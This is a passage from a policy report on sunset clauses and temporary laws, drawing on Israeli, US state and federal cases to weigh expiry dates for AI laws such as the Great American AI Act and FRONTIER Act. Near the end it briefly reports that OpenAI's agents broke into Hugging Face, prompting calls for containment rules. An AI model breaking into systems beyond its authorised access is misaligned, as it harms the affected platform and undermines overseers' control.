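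These numbers don't measure how often Congress renews authorisations on time, because an authorisation leaves the list when Congress renews it, while unrenewed ones accumulate. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reported that nearly half of those on the 2024 list had expired at least ten years earlier, and that the oldest dated from 1980. The 935 authorisations without matching funds in 2026 did not necessarily belong to programmes that had closed, because CBO warns that other money may be available for them.

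The list does show that an end date can have little effect if it is attached to the wrong part of a law. Suppose the Frontier Audit Act were a federal law and only its regulator's budget authorisation expired in 2030. If Congress kept funding the regulator, developers would still have to submit audits in 2031, and the regulator would still be there to read them.

### Temporary laws in Israel

Most temporary laws in Israel have ended. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, studied the temporary laws of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018). Bar-Siman-Tov's summary of the results, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017), gives no percentage, but a majority is far more than the share of state agencies that end in the US. Bar-Siman-Tov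 presents the finding as a challenge to the common belief that temporary laws rarely expire.

The Knesset also passes many more temporary laws than it used to. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in the Hebrew article *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה?* ("The finest hour of temporary provisions?"), searched the parliament's database for every law since 1949 with the Hebrew term for a temporary provision in its title. They found 23 in the Knesset's first decade and 172 in its seventh, although their count stopped in June 2018, some months before that decade ended. Temporary laws rose from about 4 percent to 13 percent of all laws. The search misses a few temporary laws with ordinary titles, so the true numbers are slightly higher.

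Legislators don't choose at random which laws to make temporary, so the lapse rate of past temporary laws doesn't show that a sunset clause would probably end an AI law. Some of Israel's temporary laws dealt with a single event. The first, in 1949, let the Speaker exercise the president's powers while the president was abroad. A law like that expires because it is no longer needed, and its expiry isn't evidence of whether legislators will end a policy that isn't working.

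Other laws are temporary because they were controversial. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, found that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general, and that the government used end dates to overcome opposition. Bar-Siman-Tov told the journalist Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, that some Knesset members openly said they would have voted against the same law if it had been permanent. Laws that passed with such votes probably lapse more often than ordinary laws would if they had sunset clauses.

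But Bar-Siman-Tov thinks legislators find renewal psychologically easy, because they can reason that parliament has already approved the law once. Kotler Hadari describes a rule letting security guards take their guns home, which a minister had kept extending for five years. According to a campaigner against the rule, nobody had collected data on its effects. So even where most temporary laws end, the ones that survive may get little scrutiny.

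### Regulations that expire in bulk

A legislature that puts end dates on regulations may have to deal with hundreds of them at once. In Tennessee, every new regulation expires within about a year unless the legislature extends it. *State Regulatory Review* (Sobel and Dove, 2012) summarizes earlier research on the state. In one year the legislature let seven rules expire, all minor. In the 1990s it extended nearly all of them, and from 2005 to 2010 the yearly bill extending expiring rules left out exactly one.

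This is about as close as the evidence comes to renewal by default. Legislators voting on one bill that extends a whole year's regulations can't examine each of them, and a member who objects to one rule must get it removed from the bill or vote against all the others too. The sunset may still have had an effect even though few rules expired, because an agency that expects the legislature to look at its rules within a year may write them more carefully or decide not to write some of them.

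Idaho's regulations need the legislature's approval every year. In 2019 legislators went home without passing the bill to extend them, so the entire code was due to expire that summer. The governor had agencies issue temporary versions of the rules they wanted to keep and let the others expire. The lapse mainly shifted the decision about which rules survived from the legislature to the governor and agencies.

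Australia and North Carolina give agencies more time. Most Australian federal regulations end about ten years after they are made, unless the government replaces or exempts them. A 2013 North Carolina law requires agencies to review their rules at least once every ten years or lose them. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank in the state, said the bill set up a three-step review. A count of expired regulations would be hard to interpret in either place, because an agency can let a rule expire and issue a nearly identical one. The old rule would be counted as expired, although the people who have to follow the new one might see no difference.

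In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the US Department of Health and Human Services tried to impose something similar on itself. It finalised a regulation under which most of its rules would expire unless it reviewed them on schedule. James Broughel, an economist whose research had fed into the department's analysis, recommended the approach to Kansas legislators. His *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* argued that agencies don't take reviews seriously unless failing to do them has consequences, and that sunset reviews elsewhere "tend to run smoothly". The Biden administration postponed the regulation before it took effect and withdrew it in May 2022, so no rules expired under it. The department had created the sunset by regulation, so its next leaders could remove it the same way, without asking Congress.

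### When renewal is the right decision

Excluding Ohio, the renewal rate for state agencies in Baugus and Bose's sample is 89 percent. A rate this high doesn't by itself show that legislators take expiry dates lightly, because if 89 percent of agencies are worth keeping, a legislature that never made a mistake would renew 89 percent of them.

The formula from the previous section shows how little the rate reveals by itself. With *p*, *l* and *r* again standing for the chances of a good law, an accidental lapse and a mistaken renewal, the share of laws the legislature renews is

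*p*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

The Frontier Audit Act has a 60 percent chance of being good. If the legislature renews 89 percent of laws like it and good laws never lapse by accident, then *r*, the share of bad laws renewed, must be 72.5 percent. If 10 percent of good laws lapse, *r* must be 87.5 percent, because bad laws must then make up more of the renewals.

With the other numbers from that example, the sunset is worth having in the first case but not in the second. Its benefits and harms balance when about 6 percent of good laws lapse. So a sunset could help or do damage in a legislature with an 89 percent renewal rate, and we can't tell which without looking at the individual decisions.

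We could learn more by comparing each decision with the reviewers' advice. A renewal may be mistaken if reviewers recommended ending the agency, and a lapse may be accidental if they recommended keeping it. Texas reports that about 80 percent of its commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law since 2001, but that figure combines advice on whether an agency should exist with all other advice about the agency.

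A count of lapses and renewals would record a near miss as an ordinary renewal. In 2009, for example, the Texas legislature failed to pass the bill to continue the state's transport department and needed a short special session to keep it running, according to the Texas Comptroller.

### Do sunsets reduce regulation?

Other researchers have skipped the renewal decisions and asked whether states with sunsets end up with less regulation. Sobel and Dove compared all 50 states at a single point in time. They used six measures:

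- *Forbes* magazine's ranking of each state's regulatory climate;
- spending on enforcement;
- the number of regulations challenged in the state's supreme court;
- the number that the court overturned;
- the number of rules that agencies issued in a year;
- the number of those rules with an economic impact.

The last two measures were available for only 28 states, and all except the ranking were per person. Sobel and Dove then estimated how each measure differed between states with and without sunset provisions, holding constant 14 other features of state procedure, such as who reviews new rules. States with sunset provisions had less regulation on all six measures, and no other feature was linked to less regulation as consistently.

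Sobel and Dove's result is weaker when they measure total regulation instead of regulation per person. Dividing by population makes small states look heavily regulated, since a state needs roughly one clean-air rule however many people live there. When they used totals and controlled for population, the sunset effect was statistically significant on only three of the six measures. They describe two of the others as just short of significance, but the test statistics were about 1.3, and even a lenient test would require about 1.7. For the two rule counts, they also had data from only 28 states to separate the effects of 20 variables.

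A bigger problem is that legislators who dislike regulation may both pass sunset laws and allow fewer rules in the first place, so sunset laws could accompany light regulation without causing it. Sobel and Dove do not address this possibility, although they do discuss another, that heavily regulated states adopt stricter reviews, which would hide the effect of sunsets. A legislature that meets less often might also regulate less anyway, and Baugus, Bose and Jacob (2021) found that one type of part-time legislature is more likely to use sunset laws.

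### Do sunsets make states richer?

In *An Iridescent Sunset*, published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025, Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones used about 60 years of data on the states and estimated that adopting sunset reviews of agencies raised a state's GDP per head by 27 to 60 percent. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives the lower figure, about $9,000 per person within ten years. The abstract that Quandt and Jones (2026) posted with their data gives the higher one, $14,000 or 59.8 percent.

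Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares income growth in states that adopted sunsets with income growth in other states over the same years. This works only if incomes in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the sunsets, after adjusting for measurable differences between the groups.

An effect this large is very hard to believe. To add 27 percent in ten years, a state's economy would have to grow about 2.4 percentage points faster every year. American GDP per head normally grows by around 2 percent a year, so a sunset law would have to more than double a state's growth for a decade. Yet the reviews end perhaps one agency in ten, and many of those are minor boards. The Texas commission's estimate of its savings over four decades comes to about $35 for each person now living in Texas. Better regulation could help the economy in ways that don't show up in a state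 budget, but those benefits would have to be enormous to explain a 27 percent gain.

A regional boom is a more likely explanation than the sunset laws themselves. Most states that adopted these laws did so within a few years of 1976, during a period of oil shocks and rapid growth in the South and West. Only Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota never adopted one. With so many states adopting at about the same time and so few left for comparison, it is easy to mistake the boom for an effect of the laws. Quandt's own checks support this explanation. The effect is meaningfully smaller without the states that have no good match, and it is negative for some groups of adopters.

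Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for sunset laws and published *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). The institute's *New Research* announced the article with "The Evidence Is In" in the headline. The institute's advocacy is a reason to check the work carefully but not to dismiss it, and Quandt and Jones have published their data and code, which makes checking easier. Quandt also openly discusses the weaker results, and interprets the gains as a one-time clear-out of low-value agencies rather than a permanent increase in growth.

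For their more modest finding, they compared Tennessee after its sunset on regulations began with a "synthetic" Tennessee, a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar economic path until then. The real Tennessee was about $3,000 per person ahead. New Hampshire and Utah, which also put end dates on regulations, showed gains too uncertain to draw conclusions from, and Idaho's reset was too recent to judge.

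A gain of $3,000 is easier to believe than one of $14,000, but Tennessee's legislature renews almost every rule. If the sunset made the state richer, it must have done so mainly by changing the rules agencies wrote, since it eliminated so few. The Cicero Institute says Tennessee adopted the sunset in 1991, while Sobel and Dove say 1982. If 1982 is right, the comparison treats nine years under the sunset as years without it.

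## Why some temporary laws end and others continue: eight cases

Case histories can explain why a particular law ended, which a lapse rate can't, because they record who asked for an extension, who blocked it and what legislators knew at the time. The eight laws below all concern technology or security. Six are American federal laws, so only Congress could extend them. The other two come from Switzerland and California.

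| Law | First term | Later end dates | Status in December 2026 | Who gained most from continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss moratorium on growing genetically modified crops | 2005–2010 | 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025, 2030 | In force | Farmers who sell GM-free food |
| US ban on safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft | 2004–2012 | 2015, 2023, then January, March and May 2024, 2025, 2028 | In force | A few spaceflight companies |
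| Internet Tax Freedom Act | 1998–2001 | 2003, 2007, 2014, then short extensions to 2016 | Permanent | Internet providers and their customers |
| Patriot Act surveillance powers | 2001–2005 | Early 2006, when most became permanent; for the rest 2009, 2010, 2011 (twice), 2015, 2019, 2020 | Most permanent, the rest lapsed | The FBI and intelligence agencies |
| US assault weapons ban | 1994–2004 | None | Lapsed | The public, if the ban worked |
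| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) | 2006–2009 | Short extensions to 2014, then 2019, April and July 2020, 2023 | Lapsed | People living near chemical plants, and to some extent the plants |
| California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras | 2020–2022 | None | Lapsed | People whom the police film |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | 2015–2025 | January, September and December 2026 | In force until December 11, after repeated lapses | Companies that share warnings of attacks |

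The eight laws are different kinds of rule. The gun ban, CFATS and the Swiss moratorium restrict companies and individuals. California's law restricted its police, and the Patriot Act gave investigators more power. The other three laws protect companies from safety rules, state taxes or lawsuits.

### Protection from safety rules and taxes

The ban on spaceflight rules began in 2004, when private companies had barely started to fly people. Congress let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) license launches but barred it from regulating the safety of the people on board, except in response to accidents and near misses. Supporters called this a "learning period". Companies must warn customers that spaceflight is risky and that the government has not certified the craft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* explains.

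Congress has moved the end date at least seven times. It is now January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). Several of the later extensions were a few lines in must-pass bills, which Congress can hardly reject because the government or the armed forces depend on them. One was in the 2023 bill that averted a government shutdown, according to SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations "Learning Period" for Commercial Human Spaceflight*. Another was in the annual defence bill of December 2024, as SpaceNews reported.

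In 2015 Congress ordered an independent study of whether the industry was ready for regulation. The RAND Corporation, the research institute that carried it out, recommended in 2023 that the ban be allowed to expire. The main industry groups wanted it to continue until the industry had matured, shared more safety knowledge and made more progress on voluntary standards, and Congress kept the ban. Nobody has said what counts as mature, so companies can use the same argument at every renewal.

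The FAA also estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years after the ban ended to publish a final rule. A ban on regulation can therefore keep protecting companies for years after it expires, until the regulator has issued its rules.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is even closer to the proposed federal bans on state AI laws, because it also stops states from acting. For three years it barred them from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that single out online commerce. Congress let the ban lapse for five weeks in 2001 and for thirteen months from November 2003, but renewed it both times and backdated the second renewal to cover the gap.

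By 2014 few members of Congress opposed the ban, but several senators tried to tie it to a bill they wanted, which would let states collect sales tax from online shops based elsewhere. Congress passed short extensions of the ban in spending bills until February 2016, when it made the ban permanent in a bill about customs enforcement. The senators settled for a promise of a vote on their bill.

The ban was originally meant to protect a young industry, but by 2016 the industry was established. A few states had kept older taxes under an exemption. Congress ended the exemption despite estimates that those states would together lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Internet providers had lobbied for a permanent ban, and their customers would have noticed a new tax on their monthly bills.

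### A moratorium that waits for its replacement

Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops in November 2005, and parliament has extended it five times. The ban mainly limits what farmers can plant, since scientists may still run field trials and shops may import approved GM food. The first extension gave a national research programme time to finish. The programme reported in 2012 that it had found no environmental harm specific to GM plants, but parliament extended the ban again.

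When parliament extended the ban for the fourth time, it told the government to draft a law by mid-2024 for the risk-based approval of some plants bred with newer gene-editing methods. The government missed the deadline, partly because it wanted to study the European Union's plans first, according to *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, 2024). The committee, which belongs to the lower house, proposed extending the ban by two more years. It skipped the usual public consultation because the ban would not change and everybody's position was already known. It also said that the ban had had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy. This is weak evidence for the ban, since economic statistics would not show the value of crops that nobody developed.

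The Swiss government, the Conseil fédéral, asked to extend the moratorium on genetic engineering by five years instead of two. It argued in *Prolongation du moratoire actuel sur le génie génétique* (2025) that a longer term would avoid the burden of another extension if the new law was late. The business federation economiesuisse objected in *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025) that this would block useful innovation. Parliament chose five years, and Swissinfo reports that nobody in the upper house voted against it.

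Some farmers have a commercial reason to defend the ban. The Swiss milk producers' federation, SMP (2025), pointed out that a national food label promises products made without GM organisms. It said the planned law would weaken this selling point, and it expected opponents to call a referendum with a good chance of success.

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved lighter rules for many gene-edited plants. Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*, found that both sides of the Swiss debate were calling for action but wanted opposite actions. If the two sides can't agree on a new law, the Swiss ban stays until 2030, when the Swiss parliament will have the same reason to extend it as it had in 2025.

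### Surveillance powers that agencies already use

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman had proposed that any emergency law should lapse after two years. Attorney General John Ashcroft objected that "no one can guarantee that terrorism will sunset in two years". Congress compromised on about four years for many of the new surveillance powers. According to *Sunsetting Judicial Opinions* (Katyal, 2004), the House majority leader said that the end date mattered to many members because it would let them see how well the powers worked and how responsibly officials used them.

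By the first deadline, investigators had built the powers into their daily work. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent in March 2006. It kept an end date on the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and court orders for business records, and on a related power from 2004. These three were more controversial, and Congress extended them several times over the next few years, once in a 2011 bill about small businesses.

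Of the eight cases, the 2015 deadline is the best example of an end date working as its supporters hope. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business-records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next year a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky delayed renewal in the Senate, and the powers lapsed on June 1, 2015. A day later Congress restored them but ended the bulk collection.

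In a spending bill, Congress extended the three powers once more, to March 15, 2020. That spring the House and the Senate passed different versions of a renewal. President Trump threatened a veto, House leaders dropped the bill, and the powers lapsed. By then the National Security Agency had closed even its reduced phone-records programme, so it had less at stake than in 2006. Investigators could also keep using the powers in investigations begun before the lapse.

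Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allowed agencies to collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, expired in 2026. Surveillance under it can continue until March 2027, when the last yearly court certification ends, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

### Two bans that nobody revived

The 1994 gun law banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could keep and resell existing ones. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* cites it and the Patriot Act as examples of laws that passed with an end date because they faced strong opposition.

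President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal of the 1994 assault weapons ban if Congress passed one. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association, which had wanted that protection, then turned against the bill, and the Senate defeated it 90 to 8. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban ended that September. Attaching the extension to this bill failed because gun makers could wait a year for protection from lawsuits. Congress can't wait that long to pass a bill that funds the government.

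Researchers working for the Justice Department reported in 2004 that a renewed ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure. One difficulty was that Americans still owned so many magazines from before the ban. Opponents could cite the ten years as proof that the ban was useless, while supporters could answer that it needed more time. In 2022 the House narrowly passed a new ban, but it didn't become law.

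An end date also lets legislators get rid of a law without voting against it. Katyal gives the example of the Independent Counsel Act, which provided for special prosecutors to investigate senior officials. Few members of Congress would have wanted to vote against "ethics in government". But after the investigations of President Clinton, nobody could get enough votes to renew the law, so it lapsed.

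California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years from January 2020. Police groups opposed the ban, and its sponsor accepted the three-year limit to get it passed. A bill to make it permanent failed in 2022. Civil liberties groups supported the ban, but no industry did, and no agency's work depended on it.

The ban also had little visible effect. Axon, the largest American maker of body cameras, had announced in 2019 that it would not add facial recognition to them for the time being. During the ban, no police department in the state could test whether the technology did harm or helped to solve crimes. Legislators in 2022 therefore had to rely on much the same arguments as in 2019, plus any evidence from elsewhere.

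### Laws blocked by a different demand

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began in 2006 as a temporary programme to stop terrorists from stealing or blowing up dangerous chemicals. It required the riskiest plants to write security plans, accept inspections and check their staff. For years Congress renewed it only for short periods, and officials complained that neither they nor the companies could plan ahead. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that by mid-2014 the government had not yet inspected 99 percent of the facilities for compliance. Congress then renewed the programme for four years.

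In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme again. The regulated companies wanted renewal too. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quotes a chemical manufacturers' association urging senators to pass the bill quickly. But the Senate's quick procedure needs every senator's consent, and Paul refused. He wanted a separate measure to check whether new federal programmes duplicate old ones. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, senators then left Washington for more than a month without a deal, and the programme expired.

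Paul has also blocked a long renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they warn each other or the government about signs of a cyberattack. He insists on an amendment that would forbid officials to press social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat accuses him of confusing the law with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency has the same initials as the law, and Paul blames it for past attempts to influence what people post.

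The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 first lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12 in the bill that ended a government shutdown (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, and a spending law of February 3 extended it to September. That extension was retroactive to the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The next proposal would move the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

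In November, thirty-five business groups asked for a ten-year renewal in the defence bill, and the Trump administration also wants a long extension without conditions. Only the House version of the bill includes the ten-year renewal (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap, which would keep the law in force until March 19, 2027.

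Evidence about the law has played little part in this dispute. In 2015 its critics worried most about privacy, and recent inspectors' reviews have found no improper sharing of personal information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Paul's amendment doesn't concern privacy, so these findings don't help end the deadlock. The short extensions have also kept the law's 2015 definitions, which don't mention AI, although some of its supporters want to update them.

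Expiry dates may partly explain why Congress keeps reviving the information-sharing law but not CFATS. The information-sharing law expired on the same day as the government's funding, when Congress had to pass a spending bill anyway, whereas CFATS expired in late July. But timing is only part of the explanation. Two months after CFATS lapsed, Congress could have revived it in the stopgap bill of September 2023, but used that bill to extend the ban on spaceflight rules and left CFATS out.

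### What the lapse of CFATS did

After CFATS expired, the government could no longer require about 3,200 high-risk plants to report their chemicals, follow a security plan or let inspectors in. Inspectors had been finding faulty intrusion alarms, mislabelled hazardous chemicals and missing background checks. Plants may still look for these problems themselves, but each now decides how much security it needs.

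*Chemical Security*, published in September 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the results three years later. Agency officials and companies both named the end of terrorist vetting as the biggest loss. The programme had continuously checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies can't do this themselves because they have no access to the list.

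In September 2024, fourteen months after the lapse, the agency still employed 214 people on chemical security, with 224 positions authorised. A year later it employed 52. The fall came with the Trump administration's staff cuts in 2025, which also affected other work. The lapse may have made these jobs easier to cut, since the inspectors no longer had inspections to carry out, but the staff figures can't show that.

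After the cuts, the agency stopped most of the voluntary site visits it had offered as a partial substitute. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. One said its agency contact had brought together police, firefighters and a railway company when a campfire spread to the fence of a chemical plant.

The agency also lost much of the evidence about whether the programme had worked. GAO wanted to analyse the old inspection records but found that the agency no longer kept them in a usable and reliable form. Congress would therefore have less evidence for deciding whether to restore CFATS now than it could have had in 2023.

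The programme's near-unanimous support in the House and the companies' wish to keep it suggest that a good rule lapsed by accident. But the vetting had found only 13 people on the watchlist. It cost the agency about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each person found, and a name on the list doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. Vetting may also have deterred some people from applying. No one has shown that an attack has happened because the programme ended, but attacks on chemical plants are so rare that three years without one are little evidence either way.

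The lapses of the information-sharing law seem to have done less damage. The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies might stop exchanging information without it. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining. The first lapse lasted six weeks and companies had good reason to expect a renewal, so this doesn't show what would happen after a three-year lapse.

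Congress could also repair those gaps by backdating the law. A backdated renewal can protect a company from a lawsuit in December over a warning it shared in October, but it can't make up for a chemical plant inspection missed in October. Backdating the Frontier Audit Act likewise wouldn't make up for an audit missed before a developer released a dangerous model.

### Temporary AI duties and temporary bans on AI rules

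The best precedents for a temporary ban on AI regulation are the spaceflight ban and the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Both protected a new industry from rules and benefited a few well-organised companies, and Congress extended both after the original reason for them had weakened. These cases suggest that if Congress passed a three-year ban on state AI laws, it would probably extend it, perhaps in a spending or defence bill. A deadlock could make the ban lapse for a time, as happened to the internet tax ban in 2003 and the information-sharing law in 2025, but the companies would keep asking Congress to restore it. State governments would resist the ban more strongly than space tourists have resisted the spaceflight ban, but they also resisted the internet tax ban and failed to stop it.

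CFATS is the closest precedent for a temporary safety duty like the audits. It required private companies to guard against rare disasters and had a specialist agency check them. It also shows that support from the regulated companies may not be enough to get such a duty renewed. AI developers might support renewal if they had already paid for compliance or, as Oh's model implies, if a lapse would bring back something they liked less. Otherwise they would have more reason than the chemical companies to let the duty end. The gun ban is a precedent for a situation in which a strong lobby wants the rule to lapse and the evidence after several years is too weak to settle the matter.

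The Swiss moratorium shows that a restriction on a technology can last for decades if somebody profits from the restriction. The audit firms that would gain from the Frontier Audit Act would be a much smaller political force than Swiss farmers. A duty to report dangerous capabilities to the government might last longer if security agencies came to rely on the reports, as investigators came to rely on the Patriot Act. California's ban is more relevant to limits on how public bodies use AI than to duties on AI developers.

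Eight cases are too few to show how likely any of these outcomes is. The selection deliberately includes both laws that continued and laws that lapsed, so the even split doesn't show how often either happens. The cases are also not independent, because Congress decided six of them and the same senator held up three. Even the contrast between duties and exemptions could depend on the choice of examples. Every five years since 1992, Congress has renewed the fees that drug companies pay towards the review of their medicines. The companies support this duty because the money pays for faster reviews. If it replaced the gun ban in the table, temporary duties would look much more likely to last.

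## How to draft an expiry clause for an AI law

The Great American AI Act would have set end dates for both federal duties and a ban on state laws, so it raises most of the questions that drafters of an expiry clause have to answer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, to collect comments before introducing a bill.

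### What expires

Under the draft, large frontier developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed outside auditor to check that the plan is good enough and that they follow it. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that both duties would end after three years. So would the preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, unless Congress reauthorised it. The sponsors' summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives an end date for the preemption but not for the duties.

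The summary also gives no end date for the draft's whistleblower protections, or for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that would license the auditors. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, but only from 2027 to 2029.

Keeping an agency after its first duties expire makes sense if the government is likely to need its staff again. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI might require serious federal regulation within ten years, possibly within two, and that nobody can build the necessary expertise in a few months. Two years after the chemical security programme (CFATS) lapsed, for example, its agency had lost most of the staff who worked on it. The argument for closing an agency is that it costs money even when it has little to do. CAISI would also lose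 some income if the duties ended, because the draft lets it charge fees to auditors and large developers.

A legislature can instead end only the regulator's power to write new rules and leave the existing rules in force. This suits legislators who like the law but distrust the regulator. It is a poor choice for AI because companies would have to keep following rules written for older models.

### When duties and preemption come apart

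The draft's duties and its preemption would both expire after three years, but they are in separate sections, so a later Congress could renew one without the other.

| | Preemption ends | Preemption continues |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duties end | State rules only | No rules aimed at AI development |
| Federal duties continue | Federal and state rules | Federal rules only |

If Congress does nothing, the federal duties and the preemption of state law both end, and the states can regulate developers again. If it renews only the duties, a developer might need one audit for the federal government and another for Illinois, which is wasteful but leaves no gap in regulation. If it renews both, the federal system continues.

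The worst case for safety is that Congress renews the preemption and lets the duties lapse. Nobody could then make a developer publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. General laws on fraud and negligence would still apply, and so would state laws on how companies use AI, but neither the federal government nor the states would have rules for how companies develop it. Developers that oppose both federal and state regulation would lobby for this outcome. Congress made a similar choice in September 2023, when it extended the spaceflight ban but did not revive CFATS.

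A drafter can make it less likely that preemption will outlast the federal duties by adding a sentence that limits the preemption to the time those duties are in force. Congress could still delete that sentence later, but it would have to do so openly. Until then, developers who wanted to keep the preemption would have to accept the duties too.

### What the FRONTIER Act kept

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and the draft's four other supporters introduced in July 2026, keeps the transparency duties, audits and preemption but removes the end dates. In the full text from the U.S. House of Representatives, only the emergency orders expire. The bill requires officials to review some of its rules and thresholds, but the duties and preemption continue regardless of the results.

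The preemption is permanent but covers fewer subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reports. They could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and apply general laws to developers. The word "new" is ambiguous and might spare laws that states have already passed. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause targets the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, but courts would interpret the text of the law itself.

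Even without an end date, the FRONTIER Act could leave some developers with no federal or state rules on a subject. A company that had trained a frontier model but spent less than $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months would not need a federal audit, and states could not introduce an audit requirement of their own. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it.

There could also be a gap at the start. The preemption has no delayed start date, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their plans and hire auditors. If the preemption covers existing state laws, developers could have no legal duty to do either during that year. The largest developers would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their plans were adequate, but only from a year after the regulator licensed the first such organisation. If the regulator never licensed any, that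 duty would never begin, and states still could not impose their own.

The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had asked for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing AI models. He made the proposal after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

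In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state laws. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so nobody outside the talks could check it for end dates. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said no committee vote would take place before the November 3 election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That left only the last weeks of the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

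### Should preemption be temporary?

Supporters of preemption argue that developers train a model once and sell it in every state, so fifty sets of rules for training it make little sense. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft as a single federal baseline for frontier development that leaves states most of their power over how people use AI. Representative Erin Houchin warned that a patchwork of state laws would do little for consumers and make it harder to compete with China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

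Bullock gives a different reason for federal rules: states may be unable to run good audits. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, and each company pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers the least trouble. A federal agency could set audit standards and revoke bad auditors' licences. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed.

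But Bullock thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption is much broader than its duties. Courts have often interpreted similar clauses by considering a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He therefore expects the draft to block state laws for which it offers no replacement, including a Texas law against developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Bullock would consider the draft a very reasonable compromise if it replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, but makes the preemption permanent.

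The time limit does little to answer his main objection, which is that preemption would block the stronger laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks are likely to be greater and harder to deny. A three-year ban passed in early 2027 would cover almost all of that period. He also fears that the country could be stuck indefinitely with a framework designed in 2026, since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. Under the draft, this would happen only if Congress renewed the preemption, but Congress has renewed the bans on spaceflight rules and internet taxes several times.

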